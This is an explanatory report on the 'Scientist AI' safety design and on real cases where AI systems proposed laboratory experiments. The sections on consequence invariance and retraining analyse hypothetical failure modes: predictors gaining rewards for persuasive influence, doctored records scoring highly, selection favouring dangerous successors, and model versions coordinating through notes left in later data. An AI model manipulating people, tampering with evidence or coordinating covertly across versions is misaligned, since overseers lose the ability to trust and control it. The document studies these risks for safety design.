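Even if training never rewards influence, it could produce a harmful predictor by accident. The main theorem of the 2026 paper limits the chance of that. A predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by more than a chosen threshold, compared with a system that never answers. At every step of training,

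$$P(\text{dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The predictors that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the correct posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. For example, if dangerous predictors made up at most a trillionth of each band and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

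The proof takes only a few lines, and the safety case depends on its assumptions. Nobody can directly compute $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$ in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, and that $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be small because the harms they consider need many wrong answers that all serve the same end.

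They illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10000} = 10^{-20000}$. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they offer the number only to give a sense of scale.

But that number depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. One mistaken belief could produce every error, as when a predictor takes a certain kind of remark for a sign of recovery and repeats the mistake with each user. The 2026 paper excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, but an honest misconception can produce errors as coordinated as those of a deceptive plan. Bengio and colleagues consider misreadings of language that happen to line up with a harm and reply that predictors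 with such misreadings should be rare, but that is the assumption in question.

The argument assumes that the prior, like the data, is neutral, meaning that nobody designed it to push the system towards harmful answers. It also assumes that a perfectly accurate predictor would stay below the harm threshold when run behind the guardrail. This may not hold, because many individually acceptable answers can add up to a harmful course of action.

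Researchers could test part of this argument, the claim that dangerous networks are rare, by training many networks and looking for dangerous ones among those with nearly the same loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

The theorem also covers only one predictor, not the experiment generator or the code that passes its suggestions to a laboratory. LawZero says that the argument does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor, and that its current research is moving towards those systems.

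### Evidence and reward from the same experiment

A single laboratory result can return to the system in several ways, and only some of them turn it into a reward.

| What people do with the result | What it changes | Does real-world success become a reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to the dataset for a later run | the weights of the theories | no |
| Include it in a later query | the answer to that query | no, though the system gains a memory |
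| Retrain the generator on simulated information gain, using the updated theories | which experiments look informative | no |
| Reward the generator when its suggestion worked | which suggestions it makes | yes |
| Keep the version whose suggestions led to the most discoveries | which system survives | yes |

The third and fourth rows are easy to confuse because the generator changes after the experiment in both. Suppose it proposes 100 experiments, and the laboratory runs ten, of which three give publishable results. If the developers add all ten results to the data and recalculate the information scores, the generator learns what is still uncertain. If they instead train it to make more suggestions like the successful three, it also learns which descriptions persuade scientists to pick an experiment, which reagents the laboratory keeps in stock and which kinds of result journals like. The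 training would then reward persuasive wording, a kind of influence over people that the design is supposed to exclude.

Even a generator trained on simulations breaks consequence invariance if the rule is applied to it strictly. The rule excludes rewards for *predicted* consequences, and expected information gain is a prediction about what would happen if somebody ran the experiment. However, Bengio and colleagues write the rule for the predictor and let the surrounding code use predicted consequences as long as its criteria are explicit and auditable. The generator seems to belong with that code. For components that learn to choose tool calls, such as database searches, they say success should mean a better match to the correct posterior, not an effect on the world. An experiment generator could follow the same principle.

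### Keeping the versions that work best

Separate training runs don't help much if developers choose between the finished systems by how well they did in the laboratory. Consequence invariance rules this out for copies of the network saved within a run. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to choose between these copies only by measures calculated from the fixed dataset, and specifically exclude errors measured after release. But a company with several products will naturally keep the one its customers find most useful.

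There is a limit to how much such selection could matter. Suppose developers train eight predictors from scratch, each with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being dangerous, and keep the best performer. The chance that the one they keep is dangerous is at most the chance that any of the eight is, which is at most eight in a billion. If they train eight new predictors from scratch next year, the same limit applies to that round, so the total risk is at most the sum of the risks from each round.

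The limit is much weaker if each generation starts from the previous winner's network. Picking the best of eight can multiply the probability of any particular kind of successor by up to eight each round. Over ten rounds, that compounds to as much as $8^{10}$, or about a billion, which is enough to offset a starting probability of one in a billion. This is a worst case, which would require a selection rule that favoured dangerous versions every time. Starting from an earlier network also undermines the theorem more directly, because $R_{\text{shell}}$ describes randomly initialised predictors. Reusing the old network to save money would therefore need a new safety argument.

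*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a related problem with an ordinary recommender system. The system is scored on how accurately it predicts which items users will click. It could improve its score by learning what users like, or by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The paper calls a change in the data that an algorithm causes through its own predictions or behaviour *auto-induced distributional shift*. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if the learner doesn't act on it, and changing the learning algorithm or training regime can reveal it.

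A Scientist AI trained once on a fixed dataset has no way to raise its score by changing the world. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues worry about a predictor that maximises its *long-term* accuracy, because making the world more predictable would be a good strategy for it. Developers who choose the most accurate of several systems after a year of use, and build the next generation from it, come close to setting that objective, even if nobody intends it and no single training run contains it.

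Developers also carry over design decisions, such as the network's size and the prior. The 2025 paper considers using reinforcement learning to tune these settings and concludes that it would not create agency in the real world, since each system's environment would remain a static dataset inside a computer. This conclusion holds only if the tuning score also comes from the dataset. If the score comes from laboratory success, the settings become another way for that reward to influence the predictor.

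### When choosing the experiments does not bias the conclusions

The new data in a later run are not a random sample of the world, because earlier results determined which experiments people ran. Ordinary statistics often has trouble with data of this kind. Bayesian inference does not, under one condition. If $x_i$ is the $i$th experiment and $y_i$ its outcome, the full posterior is

$$P(T \mid D) \;\propto\; P(T)\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{record so far},\, T)\; P(y_i \mid x_i, T)$$

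The first factor inside the product is the probability of choosing that experiment. If the choice depends only on the record so far, this factor is the same for every theory and cancels out. In the coin example, the generator proposes setting X about 57% of the time after the first result. Multiplying the weights of all three theories by 0.57 leaves their probabilities unchanged. For the same reason, a laboratory can stop testing as soon as the posterior looks decisive, as long as it keeps every result.

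A predictor trained on the record is a good chooser in this respect because it has no other information. People are more of a problem because they know things that aren't in the record. Suppose the technician has opened the casing and seen the wiring. She sets X nine times out of ten if the wire runs from X to Y, and half the time otherwise. Her decision to set X is then itself evidence that the wire runs from X to Y, by a factor of 1.8. A system that ignored how she chose would get the wrong posterior, even if she recorded every flip accurately.

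Bengio and colleagues allow in principle for selection in what gets recorded. Their model contains a variable for which statement the data collector selected at each step, so the system conditions on both the observation and the fact that somebody chose to record it. The system would still have to learn how technicians choose what to record.

Recording that somebody *set* X also matters. If the record showed only that X landed heads, the system might conclude that X is a biased coin.

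Leaving out results does much more damage. Suppose X has no effect on Y, and the technician sets X to heads 20 times and sees 10 heads and 10 tails on Y. With the full record, the probability that X causes Y falls from a third to about one in 55,000. Suppose instead that she submits only the 10 heads, and the system treats them as the whole experiment. Each head is 1.8 times as likely if X causes Y (0.9 against 0.5), so ten of them multiply the odds of that false theory by $1.8^{10} \approx 357$ and raise its probability to 99.4%.

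This calculation also shows why rewarding real results would encourage tampering. Going from three equally likely theories to 99.4% certainty cuts the uncertainty by 1.53 bits, nearly all of the 1.585 available. If developers scored the generator by how far the posterior actually moved, a doctored record would get almost the maximum score. Under simulated scoring, a proposal to jam the recorder so that it always shows heads would score zero, because every theory predicts the same reading. This protection only works if the system predicts that the proposal would jam the recorder. The fixed dataset also gives some protection, because a predictor cannot improve its current score by corrupting data that only a later run will use.

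### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts even when no one tampers with anything, an effect researchers call *performative prediction*. Suppose a laboratory asks the system how likely an experiment is to succeed. If the answer is 50% or more, the laboratory assigns its best staff, and the experiment succeeds 70% of the time. If the answer is lower, the laboratory neglects the experiment, which then succeeds 20% of the time. A forecast of either 70% or 20% would therefore be correct once the laboratory acted on it.

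The 2025 paper treats this as a danger, because a predictor with several correct answers could choose between them for their effects. It proposes a *counterfactual query*, a question about what would happen if the answer had no influence, for instance because somebody deleted it unread. A second copy of the system can then check whether releasing the answer would do harm, without altering the answer.

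In the example, suppose the laboratory gives the experiment ordinary attention when it has no forecast, and succeeds 45% of the time. The counterfactual answer is then 45%, which is correct if nobody reads it. If the laboratory does read it, it sees a number below 50%, neglects the experiment and succeeds 20% of the time. Critics of the design object that this makes the predictor less accurate about what happens once users see its forecasts. They are right in cases like this one, although most predictions about molecules don't depend on who reads them.

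Retraining may also make counterfactual queries harder to use. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to reject questions with extremely improbable premises, because probabilities conditional on near-impossible events are unreliable. As the record accumulates cases where people acted on the system's answers, the premise "nobody will act on this answer" becomes less probable.

The 2026 paper uses interventions instead. The predictor has to say what would happen if the surrounding code released a particular number, in the same way that it would say what happens if somebody sets a coin. Releasing a number can change its beliefs about the future but not about the past, so the system doesn't treat its own forecast as evidence for a theory. The code then looks for a number $q$ that remains correct after release:

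$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\, do(\text{release } q)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the predictor's estimate of the probability of $y$ in context $x$. In the example, 0.7 and 0.2 both satisfy the equation, but in other cases no number does. For instance, if the laboratory assigned its best staff only to experiments with *low* forecasts, any forecast of 50% or more would lead to 20% success, and any lower one to 70%. The code would then select the number with the smallest error, just under 50%, which would be about 20 points too low.

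This moves the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts from the predictor to code that people can inspect. But somebody still has to make the choice, and it has real effects. Bengio and colleagues suggest preferring the number with the lower predicted risk of harm, which doesn't help if both are harmless. A rule that preferred the higher chance of success would help the laboratory more, but it would also give the surrounding code a goal.

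### Traces that come back as data

One critic of the 2025 design suggested that the predictor could pass information to itself between rounds. Its answers affect the world, and those effects appear in the data for the next round, so a system without memory gains an external one. The 2026 paper makes this route explicit, since its enlarged datasets may include observations of what the predictor's own answers caused.

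Carrying a goal this way takes one predictor that writes the note and a later one that acts on it. Training does not reward the earlier predictor for writing the note, because its training ends before the note can have any effect. The later predictor is trained to explain the texts it sees, not to obey them, so a note reading "recommend experiment 12" would enter its data as a claim that some source made. Both behaviours would have to arise by accident, which seems unlikely if the developers train each predictor from scratch and do not select for results. If they build each version from the most successful one before it, selection could gradually favour pairs of predictors that happen to work together.

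Experiment proposals also leave more room for notes than probabilities do, because the generator samples each long proposal from many acceptable ones, while a probability is a single number with one correct value. The 2026 theorem covers only the component that outputs probabilities.

A more ordinary kind of feedback, in which the predictor counts its own earlier conclusions as new evidence, seems likelier to cause trouble. Suppose one run gives a hypothesis a probability of 80%, and ten review articles repeat the conclusion. If the next run treats the articles as independent judgements that each double the odds, the odds rise from 4:1 to 4,096:1, and the probability reaches 99.98%. This can happen without any new experiments, even if the predictor has no goal and nobody has tampered with anything.

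Recording the source and date of every claim helps only if the articles say where the conclusion came from. Then the system can trace all ten articles back to one calculation on data it already has, and the probability should stay at 80%. A laboratory could protect its own records by logging every answer the system gives, but it can't do the same for everything others publish after reading those answers.

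## What has happened when AI proposed experiments and people ran them?

Several laboratories have run experiments that an AI system proposed, and some of the proposals worked. All of these systems were agents built on large language models, not Scientist AIs. They searched the literature, used software tools and worked towards a goal that a person had set, such as finding a drug for a disease. These cases show that people can get useful results by running experiments an AI proposes, but not that a predictor without goals could propose such experiments.

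Four cases come closest to the cycle that Bengio and colleagues describe. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin to find new uses for existing drugs, and *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports its first run. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes trials of Google's Co-Scientist, a system that generates and ranks hypotheses, on three biomedical problems. *The Virtual Lab* presents a team of AI agents that designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind to new variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 tried to improve a standard way of copying DNA.

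| System | Who chose the experiments | Who did the bench work | Rounds | What they compared the results with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Robin ranked drugs, and researchers tested the top five, then ten from a later list | FutureHouse's researchers | two rounds of drugs, with a follow-up experiment between them | cells treated only with solvent |
| Co-Scientist | experts picked from its top-ranked ideas | collaborating scientists | one for each list of drugs | a line of non-leukaemia cells |
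| Virtual Lab | the agents, with high-level feedback from a person | John Pak's laboratory at Biohub | one | the nanobodies they started from |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5, with fixed prompts | human scientists | five for one step, one for the other | the standard commercial method |

### From a disease to a list of drugs

Robin started with only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. It searched 151 papers, listed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease and matched each to a laboratory test. It chose a layer of cells in the eye that clears debris by swallowing it, and a test of whether a drug makes those cells swallow more. It then searched about 400 papers and proposed 30 existing drugs.

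The researchers tested the top five drugs on Robin's list. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads, which were available. One of the drugs, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells swallow more. Robin then proposed measuring which genes the drug switched on. The researchers did, and found that a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells had become three times as active. Robin drew up a new list, and the researchers tested ten drugs from it. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

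This is very close to the cycle in the 2025 Scientist AI paper, except in how the software ranked its proposals. Robin held a tournament, in which a language model compared two drugs at a time and judged which had the stronger case. It ran 300 comparisons out of a possible 435, then gave each drug the strength $s$ that best fitted the verdicts under the formula

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

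A drug of strength 3 should win three comparisons in four against a drug of strength 1. The score measures how convincing a drug looks to the judge. Expected information gain would rank the drugs differently, because a drug that every theory expects to work could win the tournament but would have an expected information gain close to zero. The gene measurement was the only experiment in Robin's run aimed mainly at explaining a result rather than finding a better drug.

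Experts compared pairs of drugs, and another language model turned their preferences into instructions for the tournament's judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice the overlap expected by chance.

Robin's makers first built it as an agent that could call its tools in any order, but it almost always called them in the same order, so they replaced the agent with a fixed script. This is mildly encouraging for a Scientist AI, whose scaffold would also be ordinary code that calls a model in set ways. But the components that searched, judged and proposed were still commercial language models not trained under consequence invariance.

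Experts had more say over Co-Scientist's proposals. They received its 30 highest-ranked drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and picked five, favouring drugs that act on several disease processes. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. The researchers then asked the system for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, inhibited the cells. In a separate study of liver scarring, experts picked three of the system's proposed targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown in the laboratory.

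These success rates reflect the choices of both the software and the experts. Separating their contributions would require testing the drugs the experts passed over and those they would have picked without Co-Scientist. The samples are also small. Three successes in five tests are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank Co-Scientist's answers to 11 research questions against those of three other AI models, without testing the answers in a laboratory. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best. If the experts had ranked the four systems at random, each would have averaged 2.5.

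### How much the feedback helped

A research cycle depends on each round's results improving the next round's proposals. GPT-5's project provides the most detailed evidence on this because it covered two steps of the same method and used feedback in only one.

The first step joins pieces of DNA. GPT-5 proposed eight to ten reactions in each of five rounds, 44 in total. Scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies that grew and gave the best results to GPT-5 before the next round. They kept the prompts fixed and postponed any reaction that needed custom reagents they didn't have. The best recipe added two proteins, RecA and gp32, which OpenAI believes help matching strands of DNA pair up. It was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard method.

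The second step gets the DNA into bacteria. Here GPT-5 proposed 13 changes in one batch and received no feedback. The best was to spin the cells to the bottom of the tube, remove half the liquid, and mix the cells again before adding the DNA, which improved efficiency 36-fold. Together, the two improvements gave OpenAI's headline figure of 79-fold. Most of the gain therefore came from the step without feedback, though that step may have had more room for improvement.

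The screening also favoured lucky results, because the scientists measured each reaction only once. Suppose nine reactions all perform exactly as well as the standard method, but a single measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The best of the nine will usually look about 1.8 times as good as the standard. If only the best results go into the next prompt, the model will base its next proposals on these measurement errors.

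When the scientists retested the top eight reactions, many had smaller effects than in the first screen. OpenAI describes a "jackpot" pattern in which one strong outlier could carry a whole family of reactions into later rounds. This is a less extreme version of the mistake made by the technician who submitted only the coin flips that landed heads.

Robin's second-round drug, ripasudil, outperformed its first-round drug, Y-27632, but the researchers tested ripasudil at five times the concentration (100 versus 20 micromolar), so the improvement may not be a benefit of feedback. Ghareeb and colleagues accept that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer exposure. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would need to request the same number of proposals in one batch and compare the best of them with the best from the successive rounds. Neither their project nor OpenAI's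 included this control.

The researchers deliberately gave Co-Scientist no expert feedback or other outside data before it drew up its second list of leukaemia drugs, so that list did not build on the first. They suggest training future versions by reinforcement learning on feedback from experiments, which would reward the system for success in the world. Consequence invariance rules out such a reward for the predictor.

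### Compared with what?

Different analyses of the same experiment can give very different results. Robin's data-analysis agent found that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold compared with solvent alone, while a human scientist who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The main difference in method that Ghareeb and colleagues describe is that the human subtracted a background signal, but they report that this signal was minimal, so it can hardly explain a fourfold gap. The two analyses may have differed over which recorded events counted as single living cells, a judgement that varies between analysts. A Scientist AI could therefore record as fact only that the program returned 7.5, not that ripasudil increased swallowing by that much.

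KIRA6's advantage over the control depended on which leukaemia line was tested. Gottweis and colleagues measured the concentration that halves the growth of each type of cell, so a lower number means a more potent drug. The concentration was 10 nanomolar for one leukaemia line and 180 for the non-leukaemia control, an 18-fold difference that the researchers describe as promising. But it was 870 and 1,750 nanomolar for two of the other leukaemia lines, so the drug was less potent against those cancer cells than against the control cells. The researchers suggest that it may work best against leukaemias that resemble stem cells. They also stress that success in a dish does not guarantee success in patients, and one of the five drugs from the first list, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial on heavily treated leukaemia patients.

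The Virtual Lab's agents started from four known nanobodies and used existing software to choose mutations and model the resulting proteins, producing 92 designs. According to a commentary, *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a modified version of one nanobody gained the ability to bind to two newer variants of the virus, and a modified version of another gained the ability to bind to one of them. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly* singles out two designs as especially promising. The comparison with the original nanobodies is evidence that the mutations helped, but it doesn't show whether a protein engineer using the same software would have found more than two promising designs.

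OpenAI's project had the best control of the four. GPT-5's winning recipe changed the temperatures as well as adding proteins, so either change might have caused the improvement. The researchers repeated the reaction without RecA, and again without either protein, and efficiency fell both times. Adding only one of the proteins gave worse results than the standard method. These tests show that the recipe works for roughly the reason GPT-5's proposal implied, but they don't show that GPT-5 found a better recipe than a molecular biologist would have with the same 44 attempts.

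*Claude accelerates protein design*, a newer report from the AI company Anthropic, is easier to compare with work using other methods. Anthropic reports using its models Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 to design proteins that bind to chosen targets, with people contributing little beyond the initial prompt. Across 15 targets, more than 20% of the designs worked, with rates for individual targets ranging from 0% to 90%. Because most of the targets are standard benchmarks, Anthropic could compare its results with published success rates. Researchers have studied those targets extensively, which may have helped a model trained on the literature, though Anthropic also chose two novel targets. Success rates varied so widely that a test on a single target could have given a misleading picture of the system's performance.

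### When the people at the bench are beginners

Robin's makers note that it writes outlines of experiments, not step-by-step protocols. Trained scientists filled in the missing details. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI advice helps people without that training.

The trial put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet but no AI models, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025. All participants worked alone and received safety training but no laboratory instruction. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble a piece of DNA and produce a type of virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants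 had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect in either direction. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the data are compatible with any ratio from 0.24 to 2.62.

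Results on the separate steps were more favourable to AI. For growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

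The models helped most on tasks where instructions were enough. In the DNA assembly task, they often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

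Participants in the trial carried out known procedures, whereas in a human-run loop the AI would propose the experiments. The trial also used models that newer ones have surpassed. But it does show that a correct proposal can fail at the bench, which makes the result harder to interpret.

Suppose a system gives a hypothesis a probability of 50% and proposes an experiment to test it. A skilled technician would see the predicted effect 90% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 5% of the time if it were false. If she sees nothing, the probability should fall to about 10%:

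$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.095$$

Now suppose a beginner runs the experiment, and would see the effect only 10% of the time even if the hypothesis were true. If he sees nothing, the probability of the hypothesis should fall only from 50% to about 49%. A system that mistook the beginner for the skilled technician would nearly abandon a hypothesis that might well be true. To interpret failed experiments correctly, a Scientist AI would therefore need to know how reliable the people who ran them are.

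### Who had the idea?

If a system's best proposals came from people, its successes are weaker evidence that AI can supply ideas. Robin's first successful drug, Y-27632, is a mild example. When Ghareeb and colleagues looked into why Robin had suggested it, they found that the system's literature search had turned up a single paper in which the drug made the same kind of eye cells swallow more. They describe Robin's contribution as combining insights already in the literature. Finding a neglected paper and connecting it to a disease is still useful, and it is probably closer to what a predictor trained on recorded evidence could do than to a leap of imagination.

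Gottweis and colleagues tested for independent ideas more directly. They asked Co-Scientist a question that some of the team had already answered but not published, which was how certain pieces of mobile DNA that can carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. In two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's finding that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to reach new hosts. This is good evidence that a language-model system can arrive at a hypothesis that specialists reached by experiment. But people who already knew the answer had identified the right question and chosen the background information, which is often much of the work. No new experiment followed from the hypothesis, so the case did not test a cycle in which the AI proposes experiments and learns from the results.

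A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell where an idea came from. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its Claude models had found an unusual enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short repeats beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments. Anthropic does not yet know what the system does, and other scientists have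 not reviewed the results.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an article first published in The New York Times, he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript with Claude while using it for his work, and he is concerned that Anthropic trained later models on them. The newspaper reviewed messages and figures that seemed to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research, and an outside bioengineer said that many people in the field knew about these systems.

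Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company had already acknowledged that earlier studies identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic had claimed only the wider system as new, including the repeats and a second protein. Mestre says his group found those features more than a year ago.

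Both accounts could be true. Two groups searching similar databases for the same kind of enzyme might well find the same thing. Mestre accepts that coincidences happen, but he points out that both groups analysed the same 2022 experiment on viral RNA, and he doubts that the agents could have found such rare systems so quickly without help. He says that nobody can settle the question without closely examining what the agents did. Anthropic has not described its exact prompts.

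Whoever is right, Claude's speed did not give Anthropic a finding that was new to the field. LawZero wants its training data to include the source and date of every claim, and the dispute shows why that would matter to scientists as well as to safety. If a system kept that information, researchers could check whether a proposal drew on somebody's unpublished draft.

### Counting the failures

Companies and research groups choose which projects to announce. If 20 teams each ran a loop like Robin's and only the two that found a promising drug published, readers would see only successes, though the true success rate was 10%. Nobody has published a count of all such attempts, so the four cases are weak evidence of how often the method works.

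Independent checks like the one in *When AI Does Science* (2025) could help. The paper evaluates an AI scientist called KOSMOS and notes that such systems had "yet to undergo independent, scientific evaluation". It treats KOSMOS's reported discoveries as untested hypotheses and compares them with simple null models, which estimate what results to expect if a claim contains no real insight. It concludes that such systems are promising but have pitfalls. The same approach would suit drug screens. Robin's ranking would deserve little credit if drugs picked at random from the shelf made eye cells swallow more almost as often as its top five.

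Marinka Zitnik and colleagues reach a similar judgement about the whole field in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a preprint posted in August 2026. They accept that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientists, but write that the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". They want scientists to choose which experiments to pursue and AI to keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. If laboratories published such records in full, outsiders could count the failures and see whether later rounds did better than earlier ones.

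In mathematics and computer programming, software can check thousands of proposed solutions at almost no cost, so a system can make progress even if most of its proposals are wrong. Zitnik and colleagues point out that biological experiments are slow and expensive and often give only a partial answer. That helps explain why Robin's evidence rests on 15 tests of drugs, and why a research group might hesitate to run another 15 on randomly chosen drugs.

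## How much does the human step slow research?

Research can be slow because each round takes a long time, because each round contains few experiments, or because each experiment reveals little. Together these set the rate of learning:

$$\text{bits learned per day} = \frac{\text{experiments per round} \times \text{average bits per experiment}}{\text{days per round}}$$

Having people run the experiments mostly makes each round longer and limits how many experiments fit in it. The bits gained per experiment depend mostly on the choice of experiments, which a Scientist AI would propose. These quantities also affect one another. Repeating a trial brings diminishing returns, as in the example of the two coins, so adding repeats to a round lowers the average bits per experiment.

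### A 17-day cycle and Amdahl's law

Suppose a biology group takes 17 days to complete a round of experiments: five days planning, three at the bench, seven waiting for cells to grow and for the test to give a reading, and two analysing the result. A Scientist AI that planned and analysed almost instantly would cut the round to 10 days, making it 1.7 times faster. A robot that then cut the bench work to half a day would bring the round down to 7.5 days, or 2.3 times faster than the original. The seven-day wait would remain, so no improvement to the other steps could make the round more than 17/7, or about 2.4, times faster.

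This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, named after Gene Amdahl, a computer architect who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer has limited benefits. If a fraction $p$ of the time goes on steps that become $s$ times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Planning and analysis take 7 of the 17 days, so $p$ is 0.41. Even if $s$ is infinite, $S$ is only $1/0.59$, or 1.7.

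In this example, a round takes 10 days with people at the bench and 7.5 days with robots, so a human-run loop would complete about 36 rounds a year and a closed loop about 49. The gap depends on how long the experiment itself takes. The table changes only that wait, keeping the bench work at three days for people and half a day for robots.

| What the round waits for | Human-run loop | Closed loop | Advantage of the closed loop |
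|---|---|---|---|
| a 90-day mouse study | 93 days | 90.5 days | 1.03 times |
| 7 days of cell growth | 10 days | 7.5 days | 1.3 times |
| a 20-hour reaction | 3.8 days | 1.3 days | 2.9 times |
| 4 hours in a furnace | 3.2 days | 0.7 days | 4.8 times |

These figures hold only if a technician is free as soon as a proposal arrives. If people take two days to choose among the proposals, the 10-day round becomes 12 days. Mistakes also add time, because a failed experiment usually wastes the whole round. If a quarter of the 10-day human-run rounds fail, each useful result takes 13.3 days on average, so training the technician better could save more time than buying a robot.

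Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work, but good choices can reduce the number of rounds. Suppose a project needs 12 rounds at 17 days each, or 204 days. A robotic laboratory that chose experiments no better than the group would finish in 90 days. If a Scientist AI chose well enough to halve the number of rounds, and people cut each round to 10 days, the project would take 60 days, because the savings from fewer rounds and faster rounds multiply. Nobody has shown that a Scientist AI could halve the number of rounds, but the comparison explains why its proponents can accept slower experiments run by people.

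### Making up for slow rounds with large batches

A team that can't shorten its rounds can put more experiments into each one, but it has to choose all of them before seeing any of their results.

Suppose a drug harms cells above some threshold dose, and researchers want to know which of 1,024 equally likely dose ranges contains the threshold. Testing one dose shows whether the threshold lies above or below that dose. Finding the right range takes 10 bits of information, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If the researchers test one dose per round, always in the middle of the remaining ranges, each test yields one bit and they need ten rounds. If they test $B$ evenly spaced doses at once, they split the remaining ranges into $B+1$ groups, so the round yields $\log_2(B+1)$ bits.

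| Doses per round | Rounds | Total tests | Bits per test | Human-run loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 days | 75 days |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 0.67 | 50 days | 37.5 days |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 0.16 | 20 days | 15 days |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 0.01 | 10 days | 7.5 days |

People can match a faster closed loop by running larger batches, which use more materials. A closed loop that tests seven doses per round learns 3 bits in 7.5 days. A human team that tests 15 learns 4 bits in 10 days, the same 0.4 bits a day, but uses about 1.6 times as many tests per bit. Larger batches help only up to a point, because each doubling adds only about one bit per round. Robots can also run large batches, often more easily than people can.

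The loss from batching depends on the question. Testing 1,000 unrelated drugs in one batch loses almost nothing, because one drug's result is little help in predicting another's. But some experiments make sense only after an earlier result. Robin, FutureHouse's drug-finding system, proposed measuring gene activity because its first drug had worked, so that experiment could not have been in the first round, whatever the batch size.

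A laboratory with several projects can also use the waiting time by having the technician start one project while another's cells grow. With three projects staggered over the 10-day cycle, she works nine days out of ten and the laboratory gets three times as many results. No single project finishes sooner, so this helps a research institute more than it helps somebody waiting for one cure.

### What the acceleration factors measure

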